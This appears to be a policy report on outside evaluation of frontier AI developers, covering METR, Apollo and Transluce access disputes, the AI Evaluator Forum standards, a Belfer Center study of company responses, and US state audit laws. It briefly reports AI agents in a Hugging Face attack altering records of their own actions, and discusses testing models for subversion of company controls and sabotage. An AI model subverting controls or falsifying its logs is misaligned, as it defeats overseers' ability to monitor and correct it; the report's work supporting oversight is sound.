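*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first published result of METR's new access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

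The evaluators could say that this had happened, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, they would have needed permission even to describe the agreement. Still, a reader can't judge whether hidden evidence supports a conclusion. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

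The case also shows that redaction rules with narrow categories can have a broad effect. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can publish its answers without revealing how the company trained it. But measuring how much AI speeds up a company's research requires knowing what the company is researching and how well it works, which a competitor would also like to know.

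### Is OpenAI's access employee-level?

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's and called the pilot a first step. It intends to make a more complete assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

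That rule could discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. Employees like the two who reportedly warned executives before the Hugging Face attack could not privately tell Apollo about such a problem unless they were already on the list.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may have a grievance, since OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees by early October, but he also knows better than most what outside investigators could see.

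OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the list, and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Both statements are compatible with the criticism. Deep access to selected systems can answer a question about those systems, but an employee can notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, needed more than the transcripts OpenAI first selected for them.

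The spokesperson also said that no standards existed for embedded evaluations. No binding standard existed, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December 2026, several articles reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. They are based on a social media statement by Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) relies on the same statement, so the two articles do not independently confirm that OpenAI narrowed the pilot.

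The plan that Apollo Research announced in November was much broader. Its team would ask whether training rewards models for subverting the company's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when the company uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, turned these into four claims for Apollo to assess:

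1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also objected that Apollo was trying to influence a decision while talks continued.

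The word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had divided the assessment into two stages and listed the materials it would provide for the first. Faisal quotes this list without mentioning the stages, which makes it look like a promise about the whole pilot. OpenAI might therefore have offered a narrow start and meant to add more later. But even the first-stage list includes several models and checkpoints, as well as monitoring systems, which is hard to reconcile with an offer covering one part of one model's training. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the offer fell short of OpenAI's announcement and wasn't enough to assess the four claims. As of December 5 the talks were continuing and neither side had published the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

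If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale's conclusion follows for at least the third claim. One transcript of a model attempting sabotage would refute it, but confirming it requires wide coverage. Suppose a company has a million transcripts of internal use, ten of which show an attempt. An evaluator who examines a random fifth of them, and recognises every attempt, has a chance of finding at least one of

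1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If the evaluator receives a random twentieth of the records, the chance of seeing at least one of the ten attempts falls to about 40%. If the company chooses which records to provide and none of the ten attempts is among them, the chance is zero however many transcripts the evaluator reads. An evaluator could use records from one part of training to find a problem there, but could learn almost nothing from them about models in everyday use.

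### Proposed standards

The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who tested face recognition products as an ordinary customer. They ask for five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
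- **Several viewpoints.** Each company admits more than one organisation, and evaluators can report where they disagree with one another or with employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board, and redactions are temporary and limited to critical interests such as security and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding survives such conclusions.
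- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one-to-one.

OpenAI does fairly well on the number of evaluators but falls short on access, and Goodfire's role is hard to reconcile with the condition on independence. Anthropic comes much closer on access. It also works with SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of virology, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's first redactions are harder to assess. Protecting intellectual property is a permitted reason, but the signatories want the process to be time-limited, and readers of METR's assessment don't know when, if ever, they will see the redacted evidence.

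Several of the letter's signatories lead organisations that carry out evaluations, so they stand to gain from wider access. But the conditions on conflicts of interest would constrain those organisations too. Transluce, whose chief executive signed the letter, will use a related standard, AEF-1, to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This makes it easier to see whether evaluators have the access they need to test a claim. For instance, a company that claims its monitors cover all internal use would have to let someone check for uses the monitors miss. However, a company may avoid making a claim about its weakest area. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their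 findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Two audits can both be called independent but deserve very different amounts of trust. To distinguish them, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are closer to the lowest level than to the highest. Reaching the highest would be difficult even for an honest company, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some records of their own actions.

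### When access does not produce good evidence

An evaluator can see confidential material and still find it unconvincing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR had non-public material as well as the company's report. The report relied partly on an internal survey about how the model was used, and METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and their framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

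METR judged the evidence in the company's report inadequate but agreed with the report's conclusion. It based its agreement on outside evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, argues that access alone is not enough. According to EconoTimes, she said that reviewers also need expertise suited to the system, and that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods. She also pointed out that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. A better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator with complete access to the model may still misjudge the agent.

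### Keeping secrets without hiding results

Companies have real reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing resources and training are commercially sensitive. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

Evaluators can work with such material in several ways without taking it away. OpenAI's assessors will work in a secure environment on its premises, which could also support the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe. For personal data, a company can run the evaluator's tests itself and return only totals, as Amsterdam did, but the evaluator then has to trust those totals.

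These methods protect the raw material but don't help when the finding itself is sensitive, as it was in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Delaying publication would help in some cases, because technical secrets lose value as rivals catch up. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When the company lifted the redactions, readers could check that the report hadn't changed. In the meantime, a second evaluator could read the complete version and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

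### Insiders and outsiders

Embedded evaluators can study training, internal use and a company's monitoring, none of which a customer can see. But they depend on the company for access, computing resources and permission to return. This dependence can influence them even without explicit pressure, as METR acknowledged about its editing of the Hugging Face report. Meta's paid reviewer of ad delivery was in a similar position, though a court-supervised settlement backed its work.

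Outsiders who have no agreement with the company can publish whatever they find about a released model, subject to the terms of service. They can also check one another's work, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face recognition and Barenstein did with ProPublica's data. Nobody can check an embedded evaluator's work like this if the company holds the evidence and has redacted it from the report.

Admitting several evaluators could partly replace this kind of checking, but only if they examine the same evidence. OpenAI has given its four partners mostly different tasks. METR and Apollo will both study alignment during training, so asking each to review a sample of the other's transcripts would take little extra work and show how much their conclusions depend on judgement.

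Insiders can also help outsiders choose better tests. An embedded evaluator who found that agents misbehave on impossible tasks could publish a set of such tasks without revealing anything about training, and anyone could then run them on every company's released models. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want embedded evaluation to complement, not replace, broader access for independent researchers.

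Anthropic has set December 15, 2026 as the target date for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on companies for resources, but a company could still refuse to let them in unless the law required access.

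## Do companies and lawmakers act on outside findings?

Frontier AI companies rarely leave a public record of fixing a fault that an outside evaluator found, and governments have almost never made them do so. Companies may fix more than the record shows, since they can repair a fault without announcing it. Of the three US states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois will require an outside audit, starting in 2028.

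### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside findings. Its first author, Stephen Casper, had earlier argued against relying on black-box audits. He and three co-authors examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and selected those that most clearly called for a response.

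The researchers classed a finding as adverse if it rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard. They judged hazards against the companies' own published safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant. But those frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks, so a finding of hiring bias would probably not qualify. They then applied a second set of criteria, fixed in advance, for significant risk.

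A company's response counted only if it was specific and proportionate. The company had to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding.

| | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
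| Of those 179, with a specific and proportionate response on record | 25 (14%) |
| Of those 179, without one | 154 (86%) |

### What a missing response can mean

The 86% measures missing public records, not unfixed faults. A fix appears in the count only if the company makes it, describes it publicly and credits the evaluation, so

share with a response on record = f × d × c

Here f is the share of findings that led to a proportionate fix, d is the share of those fixes that companies described in public, and c is the share of those descriptions that credited the evaluation. The study found that f × d × c was 0.14. If d and c were both 50%, then 0.14 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 56%, of findings led to a proportionate fix. If both were 90%, only 17% did. Outsiders don't know d or c, so they can't tell these situations apart.

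Companies have reasons not to publicise their fixes or say who prompted them. A detailed account of a new safeguard may help people get around it, and a company that credits an evaluator admits that it missed something. Companies also lack a standard way to link a fix to a finding. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) lists the lack of a flaw-reporting culture and the shortage of disclosure channels among the obstacles to fixing faults in AI systems. It recommends borrowing from software security, where researchers submit flaw reports and companies run programmes to receive them. If each report had a reference number, a company could cite it when announcing a fix.

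Timing matters too. Companies had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out on November 18.

The record may also look better than it should because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work, and because the study could include only published findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about contract exit clauses that let a developer withhold adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval.

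Repeating the original test is a better check than searching for announcements. The re-audit of face recognition products measured how much they had improved, whether or not the companies had announced changes. An evaluator could do the same for many of the 154 findings, if the test needs only public access and a successor to the model is available. Repeating the test would show which faults remained, but it would not prove that the finding caused any improvement.

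No company or evaluator appears to have replied publicly to the study. The companies' earlier statements support outside testing in general terms. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside testing helps to "protect against blind spots", which implies that some findings should lead to changes. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims "in appropriate contexts".

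A company may also have good reason to reject a finding. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test a model that people use as an agent. But if a company rejects a finding without explaining why, outsiders can't tell whether it considered the finding or ignored it.

### Responding, retesting and following up

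Governments responded even less firmly than companies. The Belfer Center researchers found evidence that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. This count may also be too low, because a law usually addresses a type of risk rather than a fault in one model, and legislators may draw on many findings without citing any.

The researchers compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently with formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in the other industries.

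Volkswagen admitted to its cheating software only when regulators withheld approval for new car models. An evaluator who finds a fault in a frontier model can publish it but has no comparable way to make the company explain it.

Evaluators can be wrong, so a duty to fix everything they report would force companies to act on bad tests. A more modest duty to respond would require the company to state whether it had fixed the fault, disputed the finding or accepted the risk, and to give its reasons. That would have made the 154 missing responses much easier to interpret.

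*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a fuller process. The company would document its corrective action and send the evidence to the verification organisation and to the body overseeing it. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the correction had introduced related faults.

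For example, an evaluator might find that a chatbot gives dangerous chemical advice in 20 of 1,000 attempts. If the company reports a fix, repeating the same 1,000 prompts would be weak evidence that it worked, because the company could have blocked those particular wordings. If 1,000 new prompts of the same kind produced no failures, the evaluator could put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate for such prompts. The evaluator would also need to check that the new safeguard doesn't refuse ordinary chemistry questions, and to repeat the test on later versions, since further training might bring the fault back.

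Under the same proposal, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, including confidential material. The oversight body could then count unanswered findings without inferring them from public announcements. Businesses that use a frontier model would learn how it performs in their own setting, without seeing the developer's trade secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also favours detailed public reports, because they let readers judge whether the company's proposed actions address the problem.

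### Publication, incident and audit duties

US state laws impose three easily confused kinds of duty. Publication duties require a company to publish a description of its safety practices, incident duties require it to report certain events, and audit duties require it to let someone else check its conduct.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose only the first two. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to summarise in its report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

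New York nearly went further. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act required a yearly outside audit and publication of a redacted report. It also barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators removed both the audit provision and the release ban before the governor signed the final version in March 2026. A bill in the New York State Senate would add third-party verifiers to the act.

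| | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside audit | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Required | Required | Not required | Company decides |
| New York, RAISE Act | Required from 2027 | Required from 2027, within 72 hours | Not required | Company decides |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Required from 2028 | Required from 2027, within 72 hours | Required yearly from 2028 | Auditor gets materials "reasonably necessary" to check compliance |

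The incident duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are narrower than they may sound. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. That harm must be either death or injury, or the harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it.

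It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A company could argue that the agents' small changes to their command records did not increase the risk of catastrophe.

### What an Illinois auditor could see

The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

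The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which requires it, among other things, to follow the safety framework it wrote itself. If the company sets a danger threshold too high, it can pass the audit with a dangerous model, much as an employer can comply with New York City's hiring law despite a low impact ratio. A vague framework causes a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Without a number, an auditor will struggle to show that a company crossed a threshold.

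The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The access clause does not mention model weights, permission to query a model or interviews with staff.

An auditor could probably confirm from records that the company ran its promised tests. But the auditor checks compliance with a section of the law that also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could argue that checking such a statement requires testing the model or examining its training, while the company could reply that its own test results are enough. The law sets out no procedure for resolving that disagreement. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to get the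 required audit, so a company that withheld essential material would take some legal risk.

Employees might also hesitate to speak to the auditor. The law protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks when they tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about dangers. It does not list outside auditors among those recipients.

The company chooses and pays its auditor, as Meta did with the reviewer of its housing ads, but the law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding, because the outside assessments behind safety claims still come from vendors the companies select.

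Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

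State officials may see no more of the audit report than the public does. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The law exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but a company could still refuse to hand one over.

The audit report must include any recommendations the auditor has for correcting breaches, but the law doesn't require the company to answer or adopt them. The next annual audit might reveal whether the company made the changes. If the company broke its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

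A developer can also comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law that the state agency has designated as an alternative. The agency may designate a federal law only if it requires outside audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. That condition doesn't bind Congress, which could override the state's requirements without replacing them with any audit requirement. In July 2026, DLA Piper reported that Congress was also considering independent audits, in a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

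### "Appropriate" access in Europe

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. An evaluator might think that a test for hidden abilities requires fine-tuning the model, while the developer considers ordinary queries enough. The evaluator could then cite the code to argue for deeper access, but would have no clear right to it.

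Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether developers can keep control of their models. It thinks this could undermine the aims of the EU code and of the California and New York laws. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but its concern has a basis in the two state laws, because a company can comply with either without letting an outsider examine a model's internals.
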